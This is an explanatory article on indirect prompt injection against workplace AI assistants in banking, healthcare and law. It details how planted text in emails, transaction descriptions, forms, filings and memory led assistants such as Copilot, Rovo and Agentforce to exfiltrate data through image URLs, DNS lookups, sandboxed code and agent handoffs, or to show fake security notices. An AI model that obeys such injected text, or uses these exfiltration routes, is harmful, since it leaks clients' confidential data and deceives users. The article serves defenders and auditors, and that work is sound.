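# Indirect prompt injection in regulated industries: data exposure, policy breaches and audit evidence

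## How language-model workflows take instructions from the text they read

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker puts instructions into content such as an email, a contract or the description line of a payment. The model reads that content while working for someone else and follows the instructions. The attacker needs no password or account. The person using the system asked an ordinary question and usually has no reason to suspect that anyone else influenced the answer.

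*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the user, who types a command meant to make a chatbot drop its restrictions or reveal its developer's instructions. This is now called direct prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves text from elsewhere, anyone who can write that text can attempt the same thing remotely. One test used the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

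David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter's system uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The candidate never touches the system. In a direct attack, a firm can suspect the account holder because the attacker uses their own account and permissions, but an indirect attacker acts through the account of an employee who did nothing wrong.

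### From a question to an answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, is a fairly typical workplace system. As Microsoft describes it, when an employee types a request, Copilot first searches the organisation's data for relevant material. The search can cover emails, files, chats and meetings, and Microsoft also lists the web and anything the employee attaches. Copilot adds what it finds to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and sends the enlarged request to the language model. Copilot then returns the model's response to the employee.

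Suppose a compliance officer asks for a summary of last month's correspondence with a client. The software finds eleven emails and two attachments, and joins their text, called the retrieved content, to the developer's standing instructions and the officer's question. The combined sequence is the context, which is everything the model has when it produces a response. The officer wrote perhaps twenty words of the context, while the client and anyone else who sent those emails may have written several thousand.

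Copilot retrieves only what the signed-in employee has permission to open, which stops a junior clerk from reading the board's papers through the assistant. This rule protects much less against an injected instruction, because the instruction takes effect inside the session of the person who asked. If a senior partner's assistant reads a document containing such an instruction, the instruction could make it retrieve anything the partner can open.

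Many assistants can also act. The usual mechanism is the tool call, a request by the model to run a function such as searching records or sending an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the loop:

1. The application sends the model the user's message together with a list of the available tools.
2. The model outputs the name of a tool and the arguments for it, for instance a client number to look up.
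3. The application runs the function. The model cannot run anything itself.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model either requests another tool or gives its final answer.

An agent is a language model that works through such a loop, choosing and carrying out steps on a user's behalf. Step 4 creates the risk of injection because the result of one tool call becomes part of the context for the next. An instruction in the first email an agent opens can therefore determine which file it opens next and where it sends the contents. Step 3 runs in ordinary software, where a firm can block or record a request. However, Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and several searches may take place before the customer's application receives anything.

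### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

Conventional software met a similar problem decades ago in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly built site executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat form input as values and never as commands. David C warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything in its context. It has no separate channel for data where a developer could put the client's emails. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

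The weakness is hard to separate from what makes the models useful. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that models follow instructions in content, whether the instructions came from their operator or from somebody else. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the context as text "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

Developers try to keep the parts of the context distinct by labelling each one as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own earlier output or the result of a tool call, and by training models to give these sources different weight. OpenAI calls its framework for this the Chain of Command and says that every instruction has an authority level. Under such schemes, a model should use a retrieved email as information but not follow any instructions in it.

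*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the labels work by examining models' internal activity. The researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in every label in turn and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which label was present. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect. They then relabelled messages that real users had written to chatbots as tool output. If the labels worked, the classifier should have reported tool output nearly every time. Across four models, it instead gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from the user. The models' internal activity evidently depended on how the text sounded, even when the label indicated a different source.

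The same confusion predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the injection succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the injected text least like a user's message, and 70% when it rated the text most like one. Ye and colleagues studied open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so their percentages should not be assumed to apply to those systems. The gap between direct and indirect attacks does appear in commercial systems, however. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

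Ye and colleagues also argue that models that score well on standard tests but fail against a determined human have mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks, so they can miss unfamiliar ones. A model that could identify where a piece of text came from could ignore any command in it, however phrased.

### Three conditions for data theft

An injected instruction that the model follows is not yet a stolen file. Willison identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker take data:

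- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- a way to communicate outward.

Data theft through indirect prompt injection requires three conditions: the assistant has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it has a way to send data out. If the assistant reads only text written by trusted staff, the attacker has nowhere to put the instruction.

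Outward routes are easy to overlook. Email is the obvious one, but Willison also counts any request to a web address, including a request to fetch an image, and even a link that the assistant shows to the user, because the address can carry the stolen text. He lists well over a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the flaw is known as EchoLeak. The vendors fixed nearly all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outward route, which suggests, and I think most security engineers would agree, that the outward route is the easiest of the three to change.

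Exposure to untrusted content is the hardest of the three to remove. Greshake and colleagues distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text where a search will find it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it to the target. Active delivery by email costs almost nothing. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, warns that internal systems are vulnerable as well as public chatbots, so keeping a system off the public internet does not remove the risk.

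An outsider can do damage without meeting all three conditions for data theft. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a seller who controls only the text attached to its own product and knows nothing about the customer. An assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5 had legitimate access to the customer's needs and history. Generic instructions in the seller's text led the assistant to use that private information to argue for the seller's product. Compared with neutral text, these instructions raised the rate at which customers accepted the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The customers were language models and the tasks were synthetic, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown. No private data left the system, so a control that monitors only outgoing data would not have detected the manipulation.

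### A bank, a hospital and a law firm

When a bank customer asks an AI assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetches the records and passes them to the model. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) point out in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that the payer, not the customer, fills in the description field in each record. In their test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, a transfer of €0.02 was enough to put text in front of the model. Their company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents and has an interest in the problem, but their point about the description field is easy to check because anyone who has made a bank transfer has seen it.

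The bank's assistant has access to private data and reads untrusted content from the start. It also has a way to send data out if it can call external services or display a link or a remote image. If it can only show plain text to the account holder, it has no such channel, although the account holder may still believe what the text says.

In a hospital, for example, a specialist might ask an assistant to summarise a new referral and draft a reply. The assistant might retrieve the referring practice's letter, a report from an outside laboratory, messages the patient sent through the hospital's website and scans of older records the patient brought. People outside the hospital wrote all of these. The assistant also has access to the patient's private record and, if it works with the specialist's full permissions, to other patients' records. This private data could leave the hospital in the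 reply.

Much then depends on whether the assistant sends the reply or leaves it as a draft. A specialist who reads the letter before it goes out will probably notice another patient's test results in it. She is less likely to notice that the summary left out a drug allergy, which can happen even if the assistant has no way to send information out.

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a plaintiff representing himself in a Connecticut court hid instructions in his filings, in tiny white text on a white background, telling any AI system that read them to take his side. Software that extracts text from a document takes every character, whatever its colour or size. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, an alert from the American law firm Harris Beach Murtha, reports that Judge Walter Spader found the instructions after noticing odd stretches of blank space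 in the paper file. On August 6, 2026 he withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, but the plaintiff's opponents could also have read them, and Harris Beach Murtha says that lawyers now routinely run incoming documents through AI.

The plaintiff wanted a favourable summary and did not try to take data, but another opponent could. A firm's assistant may have access to privileged advice and other clients' files, and if it also has an email or web search tool, hidden instructions could make it send that material outside the firm. Litigation guarantees exposure to untrusted content, because each side must read what the other produces. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) extends the warning to due diligence and contract review, where the documents also come from a party whose interests differ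 from the client's.

None of these organisations can solve the problem by refusing outside text. Reading it is the job.

### Confidence, records and reporting

Many other businesses run assistants with the same weaknesses. Banks, hospitals, insurers and law firms differ mainly in their duties to other people. They hold information in confidence, so disclosing it to the wrong person can be a breach even if the recipient never uses it. They must also keep records of what they did and on what basis, and an assistant's summary may become part of that basis. When something goes wrong, they may have to tell a regulator or the people affected what happened and whose data it involved. The specific duties vary by country and sector, but all of them eventually require evidence of what happened.

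Activity logs and content records are easy to confuse. An activity log records who did what and when, without the text of prompts, retrieved content or responses. A content record is a stored copy of that text, together with the tool calls. If opposing counsel in the Connecticut case had asked an assistant to summarise the plaintiff's motion, an activity log would show the lawyer's name, the time and the file that the assistant opened, just as it would for a motion without the white text. A content record would contain the white text as the model received it and the summary that followed.

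David C advises firms to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. He adds that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls may give an early warning. A full log creates a second copy of the confidential material that the firm must protect, which is a heavier burden for a hospital than for most businesses. A firm cannot assume that an employee's chat history is an adequate substitute. Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and responses in the user's chat history, which the user can delete.

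## How confidential data leaves through an injected instruction

Data theft through indirect prompt injection has four stages. First, an attacker plants an instruction in content the firm will receive or store. An assistant later retrieves that content while working on an employee's request. The assistant then follows the instruction and gathers data that the employee has permission to open. Finally, the data leaves the firm, usually in a web request or message that resembles the assistant's normal traffic.

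The attacker carries out only the planting, so a security team has no failed login or stolen password to find.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*, drawing on Aim's account.

To plant the instruction, the attacker only had to send one email to an employee's address, and the employee did not have to open the email. It contained only text, so a mail filter had no infected attachment to catch.

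Copilot's search picked up the email, along with internal material, when the employee next asked a question about work. The attacker could not put questions to Copilot, so the attack could work only if the employee asked one that brought the email into the context.

Copilot then followed the instruction and picked out the most sensitive details in its context, which could include content from any email or file the employee could read. Aim called this an "LLM scope violation" because text from an outsider had caused the model to use internal data for the outsider's benefit.

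Copilot's answer included a reference to an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen details written into the image's web address. A browser or mail program automatically requests an image in order to display it, and that request delivered the data whether or not an image existed at the address. The request went through a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of web content, so the employee's computer contacted only Microsoft, and Microsoft's service contacted the attacker.

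Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click", which here means that the victim does nothing beyond using the assistant normally. In older email attacks, the victim's click on a link exposes them to the attacker's content and opens a connection to the attacker's server. In EchoLeak, Copilot's search brought in the attacker's content, and automatic image loading opened the connection. The employee might have noticed a broken image, but the answer did not cite the attacker's email as a source because the planted instruction prohibited it.

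Aim reported the flaw privately, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on June 11. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. Customers would have found it hard to check whether the flaw had been exploited, because where Microsoft's servers made the final request, a firm's network records would show only a connection to Microsoft.

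Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they describe EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to take data from a production system. Only researchers are known to have used it, and the image route is older. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, traces that route to Johann Rehberger's June 2023 demonstration against Microsoft's Bing assistant.

### Three more exits from Copilot

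On December 3, 2026 the same research team, which Cato Networks had since acquired, published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Planting and retrieval worked as before, with an unread email and an ordinary question. The difference lay in how the data got out, which Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes:

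- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link that carried the data. Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file, and the data went out then.
- Copilot ran Python code that sent the data straight to an outside server.

The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no network access. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had documented that the sandbox blocked outbound traffic. A firm that relied on this documentation in its risk assessment would have recorded a control that did not work.

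Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code sandbox on September 17, the generated files on November 11 and the Bing route on November 15, so the Bing route stayed open for at least twelve weeks after Microsoft knew about it. Cato knows of no exploitation. Copilot could do more in 2026 than when Aim first examined it, and each new ability, such as writing a file or running code, had become another way to send data out. Microsoft had closed the route EchoLeak used, but the model still followed instructions in a stranger's email, so an attacker could use another route.

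### Which controls can detect each exit

Most regulated firms already monitor outgoing data. A web proxy relays employees' web traffic and records the addresses they visit. An email gateway inspects messages. A DNS resolver looks up the numerical address behind a domain name and can log every name it receives. Data loss prevention (DLP) software applies rules that stop people and programs from sending data labelled or recognised as sensitive in forbidden ways. What each tool covers depends heavily on which computer makes the final request, because a firm's proxy cannot monitor traffic that starts on a vendor's server.

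| Exit | What carries the data | Ordinary control that can detect it | When that control misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in an answer | A web address the employee clicks | Web proxy | The proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it records only the domain |
| Automatic image loading | The address of the image | Web proxy | A trusted service fetches the image from its own servers |
| Search or page-opening tool | An address the agent opens | Outbound proxy, if the firm hosts the agent | The vendor hosts the agent |
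| Domain-name lookup | The name itself | DNS logging and filtering | An outside service makes the lookup |
| Outgoing message | The text or attachment | Email gateway with DLP | The agent rewords the data or sends it through another service |
| Disclosure inside the firm | A chat post, shared file or database table | DLP for internal chat and files; database audit log | The firm monitors only traffic that crosses its boundary |

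DLP rules that focus on attachments and file uploads can miss data carried in a web address, because nothing has to be uploaded in the usual sense. A rule that looks for account numbers in addresses works only if the model copies the number in its usual form. A link is the weakest version of this method for an attacker, since somebody has to click it. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reports a one-click flaw of this kind from June 2026.

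Allow lists, which restrict connections to approved domains, help stop data from reaching unknown servers. They did little against the image routes in EchoLeak and ReLeak, because the traffic went to Microsoft services that a Copilot customer has to permit. They also go out of date: Varonis, a data security company, describes an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that used a domain still on the allow list after its registration had expired. Anyone could have bought the domain, and data sent there raised no outbound alert.

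The same gap affects investigations. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), from a Brazilian site on digital forensics, explains that an investigator reconstructs the data's path by matching the incoming email, the employee's request to Copilot and the outgoing request. If a vendor's server made the outgoing request, the firm has to ask the vendor for its record of that request.

### Search tools and Atlassian Rovo

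A tool that opens web pages can by itself meet two of the three conditions for data theft, because it brings in untrusted text and sends requests out. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent with a web tool and a fictional company's knowledge base. They gave it a blog post containing an instruction in white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary of the post, a successful attack made the agent look up a secret about one of the company's projects, write it into a web address and open that address on the researchers' server, which logged the secret.

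The attack succeeded in 72.4% of attempts against xAI's Grok 4 and in none against several other models. These figures are weak evidence about current products, because Rall and colleagues tried each variant of the instruction only once, added no defences beyond the models' own training, and tested models that all date from 2025 or earlier. However, the route does not depend on a particular model, and it appeared in a commercial product the following year.

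Rovo is the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, which includes Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for shared documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a document from the internet and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the document makes Rovo collect Jira tickets and Confluence documents, append their contents to an address on the attacker's site and open that address. Rovo's page-opening tool accepted any address, including one Rovo had just composed, and nobody had to approve the request.

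PromptArmor, which assesses the risks of AI vendors, stole tickets and documents in a demonstration. It says an attacker could also take anything else Rovo can access, including data in outside systems the customer has linked through "connectors". A customer's support ticket could have contained the same malicious text as the uploaded document, so an insurer that handles complaints in Jira would receive untrusted content all day.

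The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because the setting disabled searching but left Rovo its tool for opening the results. Anyone reviewing the configuration would reasonably have concluded that Rovo could not reach the web. The reopened chat showed the suggested changes to the tickets but no sign of the theft.

PromptArmor says it reported the vulnerability to Atlassian on May 23, and Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number. PromptArmor says it then followed up several times over more than two months, heard nothing further, and published while Rovo was still vulnerable. It also found that Rovo displayed remote images, which can be used to send data out, as in EchoLeak.

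### SalesBleed and domain-name lookups

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work on customer records. On September 24, 2026, Zenity's researchers published a set of Agentforce flaws that they called SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes how the attack began with an enquiry form on a public web page. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each form entry into a sales record. The attacker wrote an instruction into the form, and it stayed in the database until an employee had an agent process the record.

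The agent could read customer accounts as well as sales enquiries. Zenity's researchers used the instruction to request company names and deal sizes, but noted that they could have requested anything the agent's record-query tool could reach. In a typical installation, that includes accounts and contacts. If a bank takes loan enquiries through such a form, anonymous users can likewise submit text to an agent that can read client records.

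The data left through the domain name system (DNS). Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in DNS. A domain's owner can run the server that answers lookups for every name under that domain. A lookup for a name that contains stolen text therefore delivers the text to the owner, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. Web proxies and most data loss prevention rules don't examine these lookups, but DNS filtering can. Long names made of seemingly random characters are a common warning sign.

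*Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports two zero-click ways of sending data out, one through an image in the agent's answer and one through Slack's link previews. The image loads on the employee's computer, so the firm's resolver would usually handle the DNS lookup and could record it. Slack's servers prepare the link previews, so the firm would probably have no record of that lookup.

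Zenity also got the agent to post phishing messages in internal Slack channels. Colleagues saw messages from the company's own agent, without the name of the employee whose session had produced them. Some of the agent's posting functions ran without that employee's confirmation. An email gateway would not inspect these messages because they were sent through Slack.

Zenity reported the flaws on June 1. Salesforce fixed the web-address flaw by August 18, according to Poireault, and Zenity confirmed the fix a day later. By August 20, Slack posts identified the person behind them, and by September 21, the agent had to ask before posting. The published material contains no reports of real attacks. SalesBleed received no CVE number, so a firm that tracks its suppliers' flaws through the CVE catalogue would have missed it.

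TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* covers an earlier Salesforce flaw, which Noma Security reported in July 2025. By September 8 of that year, Salesforce had stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted web addresses, but SalesBleed later bypassed this control. In between, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), Capsule Security found flaws in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that let attackers extract corporate data through public forms. Both companies patched them. Blocking untrusted addresses is still worthwhile, but it failed against SalesBleed because displaying an answer can cause a computer to contact external servers in more ways than the block covered.

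### Leakage between cooperating agents

Firms monitor email more closely than any other route out for data. A gateway can check the recipient and the full text, and a DLP rule can recognise a list of US social security numbers by their format. The rule is much less likely to catch a paragraph about a client's divorce. The message also comes from a genuine company account, so checks for forged senders don't flag it.

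One apparent safeguard is to divide the work between agents, so that the one that reads confidential records cannot send email and the one that sends email cannot read the records. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *OMNI-LEAK*. An orchestrator, the agent that talks to the user, split each request into parts and passed them to specialist agents. One specialist queried a staff database and another sent emails. The database had a public table and a private table containing social security numbers. If the user lacked permission to see the private table, the database agent could not read it or learn that it existed.

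The attacker in the experiment lacked this permission, so asking for the numbers was pointless. She could, however, get text into the public table. Naik and colleagues leave open how, and suggest that she might be a junior employee or a customer whose complaint the firm files automatically. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The attacker put an instruction in the field for a department's name in the public table.
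2. An employee with access to the private table asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in.
3. The database agent read the instruction along with the answer and retrieved the social security numbers, using that employee's permissions.
4. It passed the numbers to the orchestrator with a request to send them on.
5. The orchestrator told the email agent to send them to the attacker's address.

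The access control worked as designed, since the employee was entitled to the data. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority gets a program with that authority to act for them.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, varying the attack text, the question and the size of the database. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the correct address. Depending on the conditions, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the data about once in every 4 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in every 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in every 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked data in only one set of conditions, about once in 500 queries, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked any. Attackers who did not know the structure of the database were only somewhat less successful, so hiding it is a poor defence. Newer models have replaced all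 five, so the rates are mainly useful for comparing designs.

When the system mixed models, leakage depended on which model filled which role. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as both specialists, the system leaked about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the instruction when passing it on, so the stronger model received an ordinary-looking request from another agent. With the models swapped, the attack failed in four of six conditions, and its highest success rate was one in 84 queries. For this attack, putting the best model in charge and having cheaper ones handle the data is the less safe arrangement.

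The researchers also removed the email agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4, which had refused every attempt to email the numbers, copied them about once in 78 queries on the smallest database and less often on the larger ones. Naik and colleagues guess that its safety training had led it to treat unfamiliar email addresses as suspicious. The data stays inside the firm, so a network monitor would not raise an alert, but everyone with access to the public table could read the numbers. In a law firm, they might include a colleague on the other side of an information barrier, which keeps one client's matter from lawyers acting for another.

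Naik and colleagues warn that a leak rate of one in 500 could expose data within five days at a company of 100 people. This assumes that each person asks one relevant question a day. Each question must also retrieve the planted text and come from someone with access to the private table, and at most firms fewer people would meet those conditions. But waiting takes the attacker no effort. Alert users could notice failed attempts because the answers get worse. With an attack in the medium-sized database, GPT-4.1's rate of correct answers to the harmless questions fell from 98% to about 64%.

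### Leakage through stored memory

Many assistants now have a memory that keeps facts about the user from one conversation to the next. An instruction that gets into this memory remains there after the conversation ends. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that relies on this persistence.

The attacker sends an email containing an instruction. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the assistant stores the instruction in its memory without any visible sign. Nothing happens in later conversations until the user raises a sensitive subject, perhaps by asking for help with a tax return and mentioning their income. The assistant then retrieves the instruction and emails the user's message to the attacker. The stolen data is whatever the user confides later, so it may not have existed when the attacker wrote the email.

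Das and colleagues tested a simulated email assistant with four types of memory, from a plain list of notes to a searchable archive of past conversations. The tests covered the sensitive subjects of finance, health, law, tax and identity. A program refined each attack email over up to 40 rounds, and the researchers then tested the result on cases that had not been used to refine it. After 100 harmless conversations, the attack succeeded in 80 to 100% of trials against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and in 15 to 85% against OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Without any memory, it succeeded in 5% of trials against Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none against GPT-5 mini.

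The success rate did not decline steadily as the number of intervening conversations grew. The experiment counted conversations rather than elapsed time, but someone who starts four each working day would take five weeks to reach 100. The attacker in these tests knew the assistant's standing instructions, its tools and its type of memory, so the rates are close to a worst case. Researchers had already demonstrated the basic method in memory attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini.

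The delay is a particular problem for a firm that has to explain a leak. The conversation in which the data left contains the user's question, a retrieved memory and an outgoing email. The message that planted the instruction is elsewhere, and the firm may have deleted it on schedule, though the copy in memory remains. A user might spot an odd entry in a plain list of notes, but has nothing to inspect in searchable archives of the kind Das and colleagues tested.

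They also tried four defences. Cutting each stored note to 80 characters was the weakest, and made no difference for Gemini with the plain list. Storing only the user's own words cut the attack's success rate to 10% or less, but the assistant then had no record of its own earlier advice. Refusing to store anything from a conversation in which the assistant had read the inbox cut the rate to 5% or less, but also lost legitimate details from those emails.

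The strictest defence labels all text from untrusted sources, including any memory derived from it, and stops the assistant from sending anything in a conversation that includes labelled text. No attack succeeded against it. The guarantee holds only if the label follows the text everywhere, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might copy untrusted content into a memory without its label. The defence also prevents an assistant that has read the inbox from sending a reply unless a person steps in.

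## Improper tool use and policy breaches that need no data theft

Even if a firm closed every route by which data could leave, an injected instruction could still make an assistant pay a false invoice or give a client bad advice. In most such cases the assistant would be a confused deputy, like the database agent in *OMNI-LEAK*, using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

### The confused deputy

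The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's engineers let it write to any file there. That directory also contained the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

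The customer had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had that right, but only to keep statistics. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler worked with authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using for each job. The code that wrote the notes was correct at first, but became dangerous when the engineers widened the compiler's permissions.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because she would not have one.

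*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that confused deputies are not specific to AI, but that language models are especially prone to the problem because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. David C, in the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes his conclusion that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation.

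Much of the advice on confused deputies deals with a different case from indirect injection. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent is permitted to use a resource but the user is not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent answers because it has administrator rights. The remedy is to make the agent act with the employee's permissions, as Microsoft's Copilot does.

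That remedy fails when the user is the payroll manager and the request comes from text in an email she received. Both pairs are in *R*, so a check on the agent and the user passes. The person who wrote the email lacks permission, but neither pair includes them.

### Why every access check can pass

A routine accounting job shows how this works across several programs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets it out in six steps:

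1. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text requests an action, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent, but does not pass on the limit that the job was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The service behind the tool confirms the caller's identity. It has no means of determining that a stranger's message prompted the request.

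The user is allowed to read the inbox, the orchestrator is allowed to give work to the finance agent, and the finance agent is allowed to make payments, but nobody at the firm approved this payment. Only the user's request limited the task to a summary, and the orchestrator dropped that limit in step 4.

An access check compares an identity with a list of permissions but does not test the purpose of the request. Firms have always had this gap with human staff. A bank clerk who can open any customer's account is forbidden to look up the neighbours, and the bank enforces that rule largely through the threat of dismissal, which does not apply to a language model.

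One response is to tie each permission to a specific purpose. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes "purpose-bound capabilities", which descend from Hardy's tokens. The model only proposes actions, and a separate monitor decides which of them to execute. An agent that delegates to another can pass on no more authority than it has. In the invoice example, the finance agent would have received only permission to read, so the payment would have failed.

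The paper also proves a limit to this approach. A monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, a law firm's assistant that replies to a client needs permission to write to that client. Such a monitor cannot distinguish a proper reply from one containing another client's secrets, so it must allow both or neither. The proof concerns leaks, but the same reasoning applies to bad advice, because a misleading letter goes to the same address as a sound one.

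### Four kinds of breach

Firms in regulated industries have many rules about how staff may use their legitimate access. An injected instruction can make an assistant break these rules in at least four ways.

| Breach | What happens | Example | Why the access check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use beyond purpose | The assistant uses data for something the client never agreed to | An insurer's assistant uses a claimant's medical report to write a sales pitch | The insurer may hold the report |
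| Access beyond need | The assistant opens records that the task does not require | A referral letter makes a hospital's assistant open other patients' files | The specialist may open those files |
| Unapproved communication with a client | A client receives a message in the firm's name that nobody at the firm approved | A payment description makes a bank's assistant display a false security notice | The client may use the assistant |
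| Altered advice or records | Outside text changes what the assistant recommends or writes down | Hidden text in a contract makes a summary omit a liability clause | The lawyer may read the contract and save the summary |

In the sales experiment by Wang and colleagues, a seller's text made an assistant use a customer's private history to promote a product, which is use beyond purpose. Access beyond need is probably the easiest to overlook. The specialist in the example might receive a good summary of the referral, while her name appeared in the hospital's access log against dozens of files she never asked for. If the hospital investigated her for snooping, she would struggle to clear herself from that log alone.

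The categories overlap, and one instruction can cause several breaches. A false notice is more convincing if the assistant first looks up details about the client, which made the attack on Bunq's assistant effective.

### The two-cent transfer at Bunq

Blue41 found the vulnerability while testing the assistant in Bunq's app and published its account on April 29, 2026. According to Vissers and Van hamme, the attacker only had to send a €0.02 transfer with an instruction in its description field. The attack required no malware and no access to the customer's phone.

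In the demonstration, when the customer next asked about recent transactions, the instruction entered the assistant's context, and the assistant displayed a fake bank message asking the customer to confirm their identity again. Such a message can mention the customer's real transactions because the assistant has them in its context.

Banks have spent years telling customers to distrust links in emails and open the app instead. In this case, the bank's own assistant delivered the false message inside the app. No confidential data had left the bank yet, and any theft would have come later, if the customer had followed the request and given something away. But the bank had already breached policy by sending its customer a security notice that nobody at the bank wrote or approved.

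Bunq already had guardrails, which are filters that inspect text for signs of an attack. In Blue41's tests, the filters easily caught a crude injection but missed a more careful one, because the description looked harmless on its own and became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and data.

Blue41 and Bunq discussed several changes:

- withholding transaction descriptions when the assistant does not need them;
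- separating data from instructions more clearly;
- restricting links to outside sites;
- monitoring the assistant for unusual answers.

Vissers and Van hamme do not say which of these Bunq adopted. They report that the two companies jointly confirmed that the changes fixed the vulnerability.

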